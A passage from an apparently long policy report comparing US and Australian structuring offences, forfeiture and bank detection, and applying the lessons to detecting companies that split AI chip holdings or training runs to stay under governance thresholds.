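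A 2024 law rewrote much of the Act but left the test in section 142 unchanged. The changes took effect for existing reporting businesses on 31 March 2026, and the Act has covered a further group since 1 July, according to Bright Law's *AML/CTF April 2026 final consolidated Act and Rules update* (2026). The section's wording differs little from the older text, which Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Section 142 Anti-Money Laundering and Counter-Terrorism Financing Act* reproduces, except that "virtual asset" has replaced "digital currency".

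The phrase "reasonable to conclude" could greatly lower the standard of proof. Suppose jurors think it 70 percent likely that a man split his deposits to avoid reports. American jurors would have to acquit him, because a 30 percent chance of innocence is surely a reasonable doubt. Australian jurors could find the conclusion reasonable, and he could not rebut it, because he would have to show that an innocent purpose was more likely than not. On this reading, the two halves of the section together set the threshold for conviction at about even odds.

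Australian courts may not go that far. The wording comes from a 1988 Act, and five judges in New South Wales considered it in 2007. One held that the phrase replaces the usual criminal standard, and the majority did not need to decide the point, according to LEAP Legal Software's *Lee v R*, a machine-written summary of the case. All five approved of a trial judge who had simply asked the jury whether avoidance was the accused's sole or dominant purpose. If judges keep directing juries that way, the two countries may differ less in practice than the wording of their laws suggests.

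AUSTRAC's guidance *Reporting structuring* describes a woman named Cerise who deposits $4,000 and later $7,000 on one day, then buys a $6,500 bank cheque with cash and deposits another $9,000 on the next. Her known income comes mainly from social security payments. No single transaction reaches the threshold, but the total of $26,500 in two days doesn't fit what the bank knows about her, so it reports its suspicion. An American bank that knew of both deposits on the first day would have had to report the $11,000 automatically, whether or not it suspected her.

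### Whom each test catches

The two offences give different answers in some ordinary cases. The sums below are in each country's own dollars.

| Depositor | United States | Australia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Banks each day's $9,000 takings and has never heard of the threshold | No offence | No offence, but she may have to prove her purpose |
| Banks $9,500 twice a week so that the tax office gets no report | Offence | Offence |
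| Keeps deposits small mainly for insurance reasons and partly to avoid reports | Possibly an offence | No offence if insurance was the dominant reason |
| Has $15,000, banks $9,000 to avoid a report and keeps the rest at home | Offence | Not the full offence until a second transaction |

In the last two rows, the American offence is wider because it covers a single transaction and its text does not require evasion to be the main purpose. The Australian offence is easier to prove. It reaches a careful evader who says nothing to the teller, leaves no notes and tells no one his reasons. An American jury might have to acquit him, however odd his deposits looked.

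The Australian test is hard on honest people who can't document what they did. A shopkeeper with till receipts can show where each $9,000 came from, but a market trader who keeps no books, or someone who has been selling a dead parent's furniture for cash, may be equally innocent and unable to prove it. The American test protects these people better. Neither test gives special protection to someone who has heard about the report, dislikes the idea of it and splits lawful money without suspecting that this is a crime. On balance, then, the Australian test exposes more innocent people to conviction. An effect test, like those in some procurement rules, would go further and make purpose irrelevant.

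The balance may be different for companies that hold AI chips. A company with 90 chips at each of three sites can say that its customers live in three regions, and under the American test a prosecutor would need documents or a witness to disprove it. The Australian test would make the company support its explanation. That seems much less harsh for the company than for a market trader, because a company that spends millions of dollars on chips normally has board papers, leases and power contracts that show why it chose each site.

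## What enforcement against structuring has achieved and whom it has hurt

Congress made structuring easier to prove in 1994, but US courts still convict few people of it. Until 2014, the government used the law much more often to seize money from bank accounts, usually without charging the owner with a crime.

### Convictions since 1988

The longest run of figures is in *Internal Revenue Service Convictions for Fiscal 2008* by TRAC, a research centre at Syracuse University that obtains case records from the Justice Department. TRAC counted 11 structuring convictions in 1988, 29 in 1998, 12 in 2003 and 17 in 2007, all in cases that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, had sent to prosecutors. In the first half of fiscal year 2008 there were 25 convictions, and prosecutors turned down 75 structuring cases from the IRS, most often because the evidence was weak or insufficient.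 They turned down only two for lack of resources.

For fiscal year 2026, TRAC lists four structuring convictions. That count covers cases from every federal agency, but probably not a full year, since TRAC labels 2026 the current fiscal year. TRAC also sorts cases by lead charge, so the count probably misses people convicted of structuring alongside a different main offence. In December 2025 a Chicago jury convicted a man of two counts of money laundering and one of structuring, according to the IRS's *Federal jury in Chicago convicts man of laundering money* (2025). A count by lead charge would normally record that as a laundering case. A count based on the usual section of the US Code could also miss cases, since TRAC's *Government Regulatory Prosecutions for March 2025* lists one structuring prosecution under a different section.

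In fiscal 2025, the latest full year available, federal courts sentenced 185 people mainly under the guideline that covers structuring, or 0.3 percent of everyone sentenced, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Individuals Sentenced Under Each Chapter Two Guideline*. The guideline also covers bulk cash smuggling and failures to file cash reports, so fewer than 185 people were sentenced mainly for structuring. Any decline in these cases since the 2000s may have little to do with structuring itself, because convictions for all white-collar crime fell by about half, from 8,567 in 2011 to 4,292 in 2024, by TRAC's count.

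### Emptied accounts

Carpenter and Salzman's *Seize First, Question Later* (2015) counted 2,501 IRS seizures for suspected structuring from 2005 to 2012, worth $242.6 million. They wrote it for the Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm that represents owners free of charge, but used IRS data.

| Year | Seizures | Value (millions) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2005 | 114 | $24.8 |
| 2006 | 168 | $19.4 |
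| 2007 | 279 | $22.8 |
| 2008 | 243 | $20.9 |
| 2009 | 228 | $16.4 |
| 2010 | 433 | $48.5 |
| 2011 | 397 | $41.2 |
| 2012 | 639 | $48.6 |

The median seizure was about $34,000. In a little over a third of the seizures, all civil, the IRS alleged only structuring. In another 48 percent, also civil, it suspected the owner of hiding another crime, though the data don't show whether it ever proved one. The rest were criminal seizures. According to the tax blog Don't Mess With Taxes, the New York Times found that only one in five seizures led to a criminal structuring case.

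Terry Dehko, one of the Institute's clients, ran a supermarket near Detroit with his daughter. Their insurance covered no more than $10,000 in cash, so they took money to the bank before it built up. The IRS took all $35,651 in the store's account without warning and without charging either of them, although the store had passed a routine IRS audit. They stayed open by negotiating with creditors and using their savings, and got the money back almost a year later. This is their lawyers' version. If it is right, they had a complete defence, because they would have made the same deposits even if banks had never reported anything.

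### The Inspector General's sample

*Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, shows how typical such owners were. It covers a random sample of IRS investigations from fiscal years 2012 to 2014 in which the agency had made civil seizures mainly for structuring. The auditors could establish the source of the money in 278 of 301 cases. In 252 of those 278, or 91 percent, they found no evidence that the money came from crime or that the owner had used it for one. Even if all 23 unclear cases involved criminal money, the lawful share would still be 84 percent.

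Of the 252 cases, 210 concerned businesses that handle a lot of cash, such as restaurants and petrol stations. The IRS established tax violations in 21 of the 252. In the other 231, the auditors found no offence except the alleged structuring, and the government had kept $17.1 million, about $74,000 a case.

Owners of lawful money could still be guilty of structuring, and many of these owners probably were. The auditors read records of 229 interviews. In 141, the owner knew that cash transactions above $10,000 required some kind of form and admitted deliberately keeping transactions below that amount. But in 59, the owner said they didn't know about any form, which is a defence if true.

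In 54 cases the owner gave an explanation, such as an insurance limit or the need to buy stock, but the auditors found signs that agents had considered it in only 11 of them. Another 30 owners gave reasons that the auditors also thought reasonable, including the "hassle" of the paperwork. Accepting the paperwork as a reason was generous, because avoiding the form means avoiding the report.

The admissions also warrant some caution. Agents held 210 of the 229 interviews after the seizure. In 110 they told the owner about the seizure only at the end, and in 60 they never mentioned it. They advised owners of their rights, such as the right to remain silent, in five interviews.

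### A list of deposits was enough

A civil forfeiture is a case against the money, so the government doesn't have to charge or convict anyone. To seize an account, agents had to get a warrant from a judge by showing probable cause to believe that someone had structured transactions. To keep the money, the government had to prove only that structuring was more likely than not. If the owner missed a short deadline for claiming the money, the IRS could keep it without a hearing.

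The deposits supplied most of the probable cause. The auditors examined warrant applications or similar papers from 235 investigations. In 89 percent, agents listed transactions between $9,000 and $10,000, and in 86 percent they listed transactions on consecutive days. In 40 percent, agents cited bank employees' recollections, such as a teller's memory of a customer taking back cash on hearing about a report. Only six of the 235 drew on an interview with the owner, so judges rarely saw the owner's explanation. The IRS replied that it often seized the money before interviewing owners so that they could not move it. That makes sense for a drug dealer, but much less for a supermarket that has to pay its staff from the account.

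Some of the lists included facts in the owner's favour. In 29 percent of the investigations, some transactions were above $10,000, which someone trying to avoid reports would be unlikely to make. In 37 percent, the bank had followed the aggregation rule by adding up several transactions on one day and filing a report, so the government already had the information about those days.

Because a lawful source was no defence, agents could make their case without finding out where the cash came from. Some prosecutors' offices encouraged "quick hits", in which the government seized the money, negotiated a settlement and moved on. Of the 252 owners with lawful money, one took her case to judgment, and she won because the government had filed its complaint too late.

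Some arithmetic suggests why so few fought. Suppose the IRS has taken $34,000 from a man who has a 60 percent chance of winning in court. A lawyer costs $20,000, which the government must repay if he wins. On average, going to court is worth

0.6 × $34,000 − 0.4 × $20,000 = $12,400

An offer to return half the money is worth $17,000 and comes sooner, so he does better to settle even though he would probably win. The threat of prosecution added to the pressure to settle. In 37 of the sampled investigations, the government appeared to have agreed not to prosecute as part of resolving the civil case.

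The agencies also had a financial interest in seizures. State and local police who worked on a case could ask for up to 80 percent of the proceeds. The IRS obtained $57.5 million through forfeiture in civil structuring cases from fiscal 2012 to 2015, and the government shared $25.3 million of that with other agencies, with nearly all of the shared money going to state and local ones. Carpenter and Salzman argue that this arrangement encouraged seizures. The evidence about motive is indirect, but the arrangement gave agencies no reason to be selective. An authority that could confiscate AI chips because of a pattern of purchases would face a similar temptation, unless the law protected innocent owners.

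### What changed in 2014, 2015 and 2019

Under guidelines from 1991, the IRS had already been returning part of the money to first offenders with a legitimate source of funds and no criminal conviction, according to the *Written Testimony of John A. Koskinen and Richard Weber* (2016). Koskinen was then the IRS commissioner and Weber its head of criminal investigation.

On 17 October 2014, the IRS stopped seizing money from legal sources for structuring alone unless there were exceptional circumstances and a director of field operations approved. The New York Times published its investigation of such seizures eight days later.

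The Justice Department followed in March 2015. Cronan, then acting head of the Criminal Division, described its policy to Congress in *Testimony of John P. Cronan* (2018). To seize structured money without criminal charges, a prosecutor needs a supervisor's approval and probable cause to believe that the money came from a crime or was meant for committing or hiding one. A US Attorney or the head of the department's money-laundering section can make an exception for a compelling law enforcement interest. If a prosecutor decides that the admissible evidence would not win at trial, the agency must return the money within seven days. The government must file an indictment or a civil complaint within 150 days or return all the money.

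The number of IRS investigations with civil seizures for structuring fell from 241 in 2012 to 171 in fiscal 2014 and 22 in fiscal 2015. Structuring accounted for more than 25 percent of all IRS seizures in 2012 and half a percent in 2019, according to the Institute for Justice's *Beyond Taxes*.

Owners who had already lost money could ask for it back. Fort (2018), then head of the IRS's criminal investigation division, told Congress in *Written Testimony of John D, Fort* that the agency had written to more than 1,800 people and received 464 petitions. The outcome of a petition depended heavily on who decided it.

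| Type of forfeiture | Who decided | Petitions | Granted | Money returned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Administrative | IRS | 208 | 174 (84%) | $9.9 million |
| Through a court | Justice Department | 256 | 41 (16%) | $1.9 million |

The Justice Department kept $22.2 million. Cronan said that some of the petitioners it refused had convictions or had committed other crimes such as fraud, and that some had continued structuring after the forfeiture. The court cases may well have been more serious on average. Even so, the IRS had recommended relief in 194 of the 256. A case usually went to court because the owner had filed a claim to contest the seizure, so owners who contested seizures may have ended up worse off than those who didn't.

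Congress turned the IRS policy into law on 1 July 2019, in section 1201 of the Taxpayer First Act. The section began as a bill named after three owners whose accounts the IRS had seized, and both houses passed the Act unanimously, according to the Institute for Justice's *Trump Signs Bill to Protect Small-Business Owners from IRS Seizures* (2019). The IRS may now seize property for structuring only if it came from an illegal source or the funds were structured to conceal another crime. Under the procedure summarised in PolicyRisk's *Title 31, §5317*, the IRS must try to find and notify the owners within 30 days, with one extension of up to 30 days for an imminent threat to national security or safety. An owner then has 30 days to ask for a hearing, and the IRS must return the property unless a court finds probable cause for both the structuring and the illegal source or concealment.

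The Act does not change the crime of structuring, so prosecutors can still charge someone who structures wages or savings. A shopkeeper who splits deposits to hide criminal tax evasion can still lose the money. The Act's limits on seizure bind only the IRS. For other agencies, the limits come from Justice Department policy, which a later attorney general could withdraw.

### Whether lawful money should count

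Cronan defended the offence much as Justice Blackmun had in *Ratzlaf*, arguing that structuring deprives the government of information and that the purpose test protects innocent depositors. Investigators use cash reports to find crimes they don't yet know about, so they can't be expected to prove the underlying crime before acting against someone who has prevented the report. Koskinen and Weber added that people structure lawful earnings to avoid tax on them.

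IRS criminal investigators checked 94 percent of their cases against Bank Secrecy Act reports in fiscal 2025 and ran more than 3.9 million searches (IRS 2026). These figures show how routinely investigators consult the reports, but they include searches that found nothing useful. They also cover suspicious activity reports, which a structured deposit may prompt.

When the Inspector General recommended returning the $17.1 million, the IRS objected that the law doesn't require the money to come from an illegal source. Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases* reports that Weber wrote that the IRS's programme had never violated the structuring laws. The auditors accepted that the seizures were legal, but objected that the agency had mostly used forfeiture against shops, when its own manual described it as a way to break up criminal enterprises.

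Carpenter and Salzman go further and want Congress to abolish civil forfeiture, so that the government could take property only after a conviction. Failing that, they want it to raise the standard of proof and stop agencies from keeping the proceeds of forfeiture. They also argue that the offence traps people who have never heard of structuring.

The critics have the stronger argument about seizures. A purpose test protects people only if someone examines their purpose before their money is seized, and the IRS usually did so afterwards. The critics' case against the offence itself is weaker. If the offence covered only criminal money, prosecutors would have to prove the hidden crime first, and a careful criminal would have good reason to prevent the reports that might reveal it. The 2019 Act is therefore a sensible compromise, though it would be better if it covered every agency.

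### Has the offence deterred anyone?

None of these figures measures deterrence. The number of convictions in a year is

*C* = *N* × *d* × *r*

where *N* is the number of people who structure, *d* is the share the authorities detect and *r* is the share of those whom courts convict. If 1,000 people structure, the authorities detect 5 percent and courts convict half of those, there are 25 convictions. If 5,000 people structure and the authorities detect 1 percent, there are also 25. Structuring is five times as common in the second case, but the statistics look the same. Seizures have the same defect. Those in civil structuring cases became much rarer in fiscal 2015 because the IRS had changed its policy, and it would be absurd to conclude that most structurers had given up.

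Cronan said that some petitioners went on structuring, so losing the money didn't stop everyone. But he didn't say how many, and owners who stopped wouldn't appear in his evidence. The threat of punishment also can't deter people who don't know that splitting transactions is a crime.

A study of behaviour around the reporting threshold would be more informative. Economists study tax thresholds this way, looking for "bunching", an unusually large number of cases just on the favourable side. Suppose a bank receives 1,400 deposits between $9,000 and $10,000 in a month, when the pattern at other amounts suggests it should receive 1,000. The extra 400 are a rough estimate of the deposits customers kept small to avoid a report. The estimate includes some deposits kept small because of $10,000 insurance limits, and it misses anyone who splits money into deposits of $6,000.

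Bunching on its own measures avoidance of the report. To learn whether enforcement discourages that avoidance, researchers would have to compare the excess before and after a change in enforcement. October 2014, when the IRS largely stopped seizing lawful money, is an obvious date to choose. If the seizures had been deterring people, the excess should have grown afterward. The comparison would need banks' own records, because the government doesn't routinely receive reports of cash deposits below the threshold. Even a smaller excess might not mean more reports, since frightened customers could keep their cash at home.

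## Finding split transactions and split chip holdings

Researchers would need records of small deposits to study bunching, and a bank can use the same records to search for individual split transactions. When a customer spreads deposits over several days, the authorities will probably learn of them only from a suspicious activity report.

### From an alert to a report

FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, a chapter of the US bank examiners' manual, divides the work of finding and reporting unusual activity into five parts. The bank identifies unusual activity, investigates the alert, decides whether to report it, files the report, and watches for the same activity afterwards. In a small bank one person may do several of these jobs, while a large bank may have a department for each.

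Alerts come from staff, police enquiries and software. The simplest software lists every transaction that fits a filter, such as cash transactions between $7,000 and $10,000. Another filter in the manual looks for smaller sums, such as $3,000 at a time, that add up to $30,000 within 15 days, so it can catch a customer whose deposits are all far below the threshold. The manual also warns banks about filters that flag only daily cash totals above $10,000, because people who split transactions often stay just under that amount.

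More elaborate systems compare customers with their own past behaviour or with similar businesses. Comparing them with similar businesses helps detect customers who have behaved oddly from the start. For example, a cheque-cashing shop normally withdraws cash to pay the people who bring it cheques. A shop that instead deposits large amounts of cash every week would stand out from other cheque-cashing shops, even though its own behaviour has been steady.

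An employee then reviews the alert against the customer's account history and type of business. The bank must file a report if the transactions total at least $5,000 and it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that someone designed them to evade a cash report. It has 30 days to file after it first detects the facts, or 60 if it can't identify a suspect. Federal law protects the bank from civil liability to the customer for filing the report.

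Banks have often been unsure whether to report deposits merely because they are close to $10,000. *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), which FinCEN issued jointly with four bank regulators in October 2025, says that a bank doesn't have to report such deposits unless it has some further reason to suspect evasion. The bank also doesn't have to record why it decided against filing, or separately review a customer it has already reported. This guidance did not change the law, but it let banks drop some work that the law had never required. If a bank keeps no record of its decision, however, an examiner will find it harder to tell whether the bank considered an alert carefully or ignored it.

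Institutions filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports and 21.5 million currency transaction reports in fiscal year 2025, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Three years earlier, they filed 4.3 million and 20.6 million. Structuring is among the suspected crimes that banks report most often, according to FFIEC.

In fiscal 2025, a suspicious activity report was about 43 times as likely as a currency transaction report to start an IRS criminal investigation. Of the investigations that IRS criminal investigators opened that year, 11.7 percent began with a report under the Bank Secrecy Act. Suspicious activity reports accounted for 89.3 percent of those and currency transaction reports for 9.2 percent, although there were more than four times as many currency transaction reports. Currency transaction reports are still useful once an investigation is under way.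 In about two-thirds of the new investigations, the main subject appeared in at least one such report.

### Most alerts are false

Structuring is rare, so even accurate software mostly flags innocent people. A hypothetical bank has one million customers, of whom 0.1 percent, or 1,000, structure their deposits. Its software flags 90 percent of the structurers, or 900 people, and 2 percent of the other 999,000 customers, or 19,980 people. Only about 4.3 percent of the flagged customers are structuring.

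The share of alerts that are true is

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

where *p* is the share of customers who structure, *s* is the share of structurers the software flags and *f* is the share of other customers it flags. When *p* is this small, the bank gains little by raising *s*. Software that caught every structurer would increase the share of true alerts only to 4.8 percent. If *f* fell from 2 percent to 0.2 percent, the share would rise to 31 percent.

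Review by employees can have a similar effect. Suppose reviewers dismiss 95 percent of the false alerts and 10 percent of the true ones. The bank then files reports on 810 structurers and 999 innocent customers, so 45 percent of its reports are correct. At 20 minutes an alert, the review takes 6,960 hours, or about a year's work for four people. The bank still fails to report 190 structurers, because the software missed 100 and the reviewers cleared 90.

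An alert is therefore a good reason to look at an account more closely, but not to freeze it. Even a filed report may well concern someone innocent, which is another reason not to seize money before asking the owner about the deposits.

A chip authority would have an easier task because it would deal with far fewer holders. If 5,000 companies held chips and 1 percent of them split their holdings, software with the same accuracy would flag 45 splitters and 99 innocent companies. Almost a third of the alerts would be correct, and inspectors could visit all 144 companies.

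### Two banks that failed to report

All of this depends on the bank meeting its obligations. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia failed to meet them, largely through carelessness. In May 2012 it introduced machines that counted cash deposits and credited them instantly. People could use the machines anonymously, at any hour and with no limit on the amount. The first five took in A$868,825 in their first month. By May 2017 the bank had 805 machines, which took in about A$1.7 billion in a month.

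According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Transaction Reports and Analysis Centre v Commonwealth Bank of Australia Limited* (2018), the bank introduced a new transaction code for cash deposits but did not update the program that selected deposits for reporting. As a result, it filed 53,506 threshold reports late, covering A$624.7 million and about 95 percent of the machines' reportable deposits from November 2012 to September 2015. Customers using these machines therefore had little need to split their cash to avoid prompt reporting. The bank discovered the error only when AUSTRAC, the regulator, pointed out anomalies in its reporting.

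A separate mistake in merging data from two computer systems disrupted the alerts on 778,370 accounts for three years. The court said the bank had also repeatedly failed to report "obvious and very specific patterns of structuring" that it had already identified.

On 120 occasions of this kind, the bank failed to report its suspicions on time. In 40 of them it had reported the same customer for similar activity within the previous three months, and in 69 the police had already asked it about the accounts. Australian law required a report within three business days of each suspicion, but staff may have thought that another report would add nothing. The court found no deliberate breach and approved an agreed penalty of A$700 million.

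TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, failed to monitor its transactions adequately mainly because its executives kept the budget flat while profits and risks grew. As a result, the bank did not monitor 92 percent of its transaction volume, worth about $18.3 trillion, from January 2018 to April 2024, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024). Most of that volume was electronic transfers and cheques, so the gap doesn't by itself explain the bank's failures with cash. But the U.S. Department of Justice found that the bank made no substantive update to its monitoring software from at least 2014 through 2022, despite knowing about the software's weaknesses.

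The bank also had too few people to review the alerts it did receive. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) describes extensive backlogs from 2016 through 2019. In 2016 the head of the investigations unit told senior managers that the unit was more than a dozen employees short, but recommended waiting before hiring anyone. This person later became the officer responsible for the bank's compliance with the Bank Secrecy Act.

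One money-laundering network moved more than $470 million through TD Bank by depositing cash in nominees' accounts. The network gave bank employees gift cards worth more than $57,000 to keep them processing the deposits. Many of the deposits were well above $10,000, so the bank had to report them, but employees left out the name of the person who had brought the cash. Investigators reading those reports would have seen the nominees but missed the person who connected them. TD Bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 and agreed to pay more than $1.8 billion, and FinCEN imposed a separate penalty of $1.3 billion.

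A chip distributor would have the same conflict of interest as TD Bank, because it earns money from the customers it would have to report. An authority should check the reports against other information, as AUSTRAC did. If a distributor's sales doubled in a year and its reports did not increase, the authority would have reason to ask why.

### An excess just below the threshold

An authority can also look for splitting across a whole population, without suspecting anyone in particular, by testing for bunching just below the threshold.

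If *O* is the observed number of cases there and *E* the number that the pattern at other sizes suggests, the excess is *O* − *E*. To judge whether chance could explain it, the authority divides the excess by the usual random variation in such a count, which is about √*E* if the cases are independent:

*z* = (*O* − *E*) / √*E*

A value of *z* between −2 and 2 is unremarkable, while a value above 3 is hard to attribute to chance.

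For chips, there is an obvious difficulty. If companies declare only holdings above a threshold, the authority has no count of those just below it. It needs a second, lower threshold for declarations. Suppose companies must declare every site with more than 16 H100-equivalents, and more demanding monitoring begins above 100. The authority might then see these invented figures:

| H100-equivalents at the site | Expected sites | Declared sites |
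| --- | --- | --- |
| 71–80 | 100 | 102 |
| 81–90 | 90 | 88 |
| 91–100 | 80 | 125 |
| 101–110 | 70 | 52 |
| 111–120 | 60 | 59 |

The band from 91 to 100 has an excess of 45 sites, and *z* is 45/√80, or about 5. Chance alone would produce an excess this large less than once in 100,000 tries.

Some of these companies may have bought fewer chips instead of splitting their holdings. A company that wanted 105 chips but settled for 98 adds one site just below the threshold and removes one just above it. A company that splits a 288-chip site into three sites of 96 adds three sites just below the threshold and removes one from far above it. In the table, the 45 extra sites below the threshold far outnumber the 19 missing from the two bands above it, which suggests that splitting explains at least part of the excess.

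The test doesn't show which sites split their holdings. About 80 of the 125 sites would have been in that band anyway, and their declarations look the same as those of the other sites. An authority that accused one of the 125 at random would be wrong about 64 percent of the time.

The whole excess may also have an innocent explanation. Data-centre chips often come in servers of eight, and 12 servers make 96 chips, so many holdings could fall in the band just because 12 servers fit conveniently in a room. The authority could check this by comparing the figures with those from before the threshold existed. If it later moved the threshold to 150 and the excess moved too, it could be fairly sure the threshold was the cause.

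The formula also assumes that companies choose the sizes of their sites independently. One retailer that installed 96 chips at each of 45 regional offices could produce the entire excess. The next step should therefore be to group the sites by owner, using the attribution rule. A parent company with 20 sites in the band should have to explain them, but a hospital with one site probably shouldn't.

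A splitter who knew about the test could avoid the crowded band by using smaller sites. But dividing 288 chips into sites of no more than 60 takes five sites instead of three, so the test would at least make splitting more expensive.

### Adding up a customer's computing jobs

Site counts give no information about customers who rent chips. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes a way for cloud providers to find customers who divide one large training run into several jobs. It calls this "compute structuring" and compares it with splitting cash transactions. A customer might run the jobs one after another or at the same time, use several accounts or providers, or disguise the jobs as something other than AI training.

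A cloud provider knows roughly as much about a job as a bank knows about a deposit. The customer has to specify how many machines they want and for how long, and the provider has to know who will pay. Providers also measure traffic between machines, data entering and leaving, and energy use, and some measure how busy the chips are. For privacy reasons, they do not inspect the customer's code or data, so they can tell how much computing a customer did but have to infer what it was for.

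The method begins by sorting jobs. If the customer declares that a job is training, the provider accepts that. Otherwise, the provider compares the job's total operations, operations per second and speed of the connections between machines with set limits. A job at or above all three limits counts as training, and one at or above only some of them counts as potential training. The provider leaves out jobs below all three.

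The limit on total operations has to be much lower than the legal threshold, or the pieces of a split run would fall below it and be missed at this stage. Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations where the legal threshold is 10<sup>26</sup>, so a piece one-hundredth the size of a reportable run would still reach the limit. The 10<sup>26</sup> figure comes from a 2023 US executive order that has since been revoked.

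The second algorithm adds up one customer's jobs. For every possible time interval, it totals the jobs that ran in sequence. It also totals jobs that ran at the same time if they exchanged more than a set amount of data, then combines the two kinds. It marks the customer for inspection if a total reaches the legal threshold or if the customer is computing fast enough to finish a leading model within a few years.

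For example, a customer might run four jobs of 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in four successive months. Each is below 10<sup>26</sup>, but together they total 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup>, so the algorithm marks the customer. Because the algorithm checks every interval, the customer can't avoid this by waiting for the next day or month, as a bank customer can under the US aggregation rule.

The proposal rests on five assumptions:

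- Fewer than ten cloud providers can run the largest training jobs.
- Providers can record the necessary measurements without invading customers' privacy.
- Providers verify who their customers are.
- Providers share information about large jobs with one another or with a regulator.
- Customers want to finish a new model within about 18 months.

The last assumption makes the problem manageable. Training usually takes about 100 days, and Seferis and Fist would count it as a success if their method forced an evader to take three years or more, because the field would have advanced by then. They also accept many false alarms, reasoning that few companies can afford such training and inspectors could check them all. That is reasonable for the largest training runs, but less so if a regulator applied the method to much smaller jobs.

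The assumption about sharing seems the weakest. Providers only partly meet it today, and Seferis and Fist acknowledge that the United States, the EU and China would have to coordinate. There is a modest precedent in US banking, where the law lets banks share information with one another about suspected money laundering. More than 7,200 institutions have registered to do so, according to FinCEN, but only 1.4 percent of suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2025, about 65,480, mentioned such sharing.

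The algorithm also starts from a single customer ID, so five nominees who each open an account with genuine papers produce five separate totals, unless the identity checks reveal that they work for the same person. Seferis and Fist conclude that their method can detect every form of splitting they describe, except parallel jobs that exchange almost no data. This overstates how well the method detects splitting through nominees, who cause the same problem for providers as they do for banks.

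Seferis and Fist argue for their method but did not test it on data. They note that public records of cloud jobs are not representative of the largest AI training runs. So nobody knows what share of split runs the method would catch, or how many innocent customers it would flag.

Even a well-tested version would measure computing jobs, while a chip threshold applies to the number of chips a company holds. A company that runs 1,000 chips for 100 days does the same amount of computing as one that runs 100 identical chips for 1,000 days, but its holding is ten times as large. A company with 1,000 chips still in their boxes has a large holding and no jobs. If a company keeps its own chips in its own building, no cloud provider records what they do.

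### Holdings that no provider sees

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the AI industry, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, or 78 percent, to the companies that own them, according to figures used in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). It attributed about 1.1 million of the rest to China without naming the owners. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners.

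Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. That would be enough for 100 sites with 10,000 chips each, or more than 66,000 sites with 15 each.

Epoch AI has located only 15 percent of the chips, partly because it looked only for large data centres. So on present evidence, an authority would have a better starting point for an aggregate threshold than for a per-site one, at least for large and well-known owners.

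Searching for chips from outside a building works well only for large sites. A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. In one test, a program that examined satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that level. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or hotel. At 100, everything fits in a 12-metre container and nothing distinctive is visible from outside.

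Electricity records also become less useful as sites get smaller. Between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, according to an estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, so an authority could examine each one. A site with 100 H100-equivalents uses about as much power as an ordinary medium-sized business, of which there are millions. If a filter wrongly flagged 2 percent of two million businesses, inspectors would have 40,000 innocent ones to visit.

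Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites become much harder to detect below about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They caution that this number comes from a single analysis of public information, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. The number also assumes that nobody is trying to hide, and they think that even sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents might escape notice if someone is. The limit of 16 in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is 625 times smaller than 10,000, so satellites and electricity meters could do very little to enforce it.

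Sales records do not have this weakness, because a sale produces an invoice no matter where the buyer puts the chip. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, and only three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, so Koopmanschap and Barten expect that governments could track new chips from the factory onwards. If they did, they would need to search only for chips sold before tracking began.

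With complete sales records, an authority could calculate how many chips in its country are missing from the declarations:

*G* = *S* − *D* − *X* − *R*

Here *G* is the gap, *S* is the number of chips sold to buyers in the country, *D* the number declared, *X* the number re-exported and *R* the number scrapped. If *S* is 500,000, *D* is 465,000, *X* is 20,000 and *R* is 9,000, the gap is 6,000 chips.

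Some of those chips may belong to small holders who don't have to declare them. An error of 1.2 percent in the sales figure would also produce an apparent gap of 6,000. Like the count of sites below a threshold, the total shows that something may be wrong but doesn't identify anyone. Serial numbers would make the total much more useful, because the authority could list the missing chips and ask the last recorded buyer of each one where it went.

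The draft agreement's "reasonable effort" to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent falls well short of that. Scher and colleagues expect few loose chips to remain unaccounted for after governments have catalogued the clusters, and they count on whistleblowers to help find new ones. This seems adequate for hobbyists but not for a buyer who uses nominees. An order for 15 H100s falls under the provision, but "reasonable effort" doesn't require sellers to record the buyer's identity or anyone to combine different sellers' records, as the pharmacies' shared log does.

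Sellers could look for some of the same signs as banks. If 20 small companies held chips with consecutive serial numbers, that would suggest that one buyer had ordered the chips together and distributed them, as with consecutively numbered money orders. A shared delivery address or a single account paying several companies' invoices would also suggest a link. A distributor that noticed such a pattern could file the equivalent of a suspicious activity report, and the authority could then ask each company who controls it.

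Old chips and smuggled ones may have no reliable sales record, and for those an authority would depend more on people who know about them. If each of *k* people who know about a hidden holding has an independent chance *q* of reporting it, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*k*</sup>

With *q* at 1 percent, the chance of a report is about 5 percent if five people could make one and about 95 percent if 300 could. Splitting a holding among 100 sites with three employees each may not raise the chance to 95 percent, because a technician who looks after 15 chips in one room sees nothing unlawful. Only people who know about the other sites have anything to report, and there may be only five of them.

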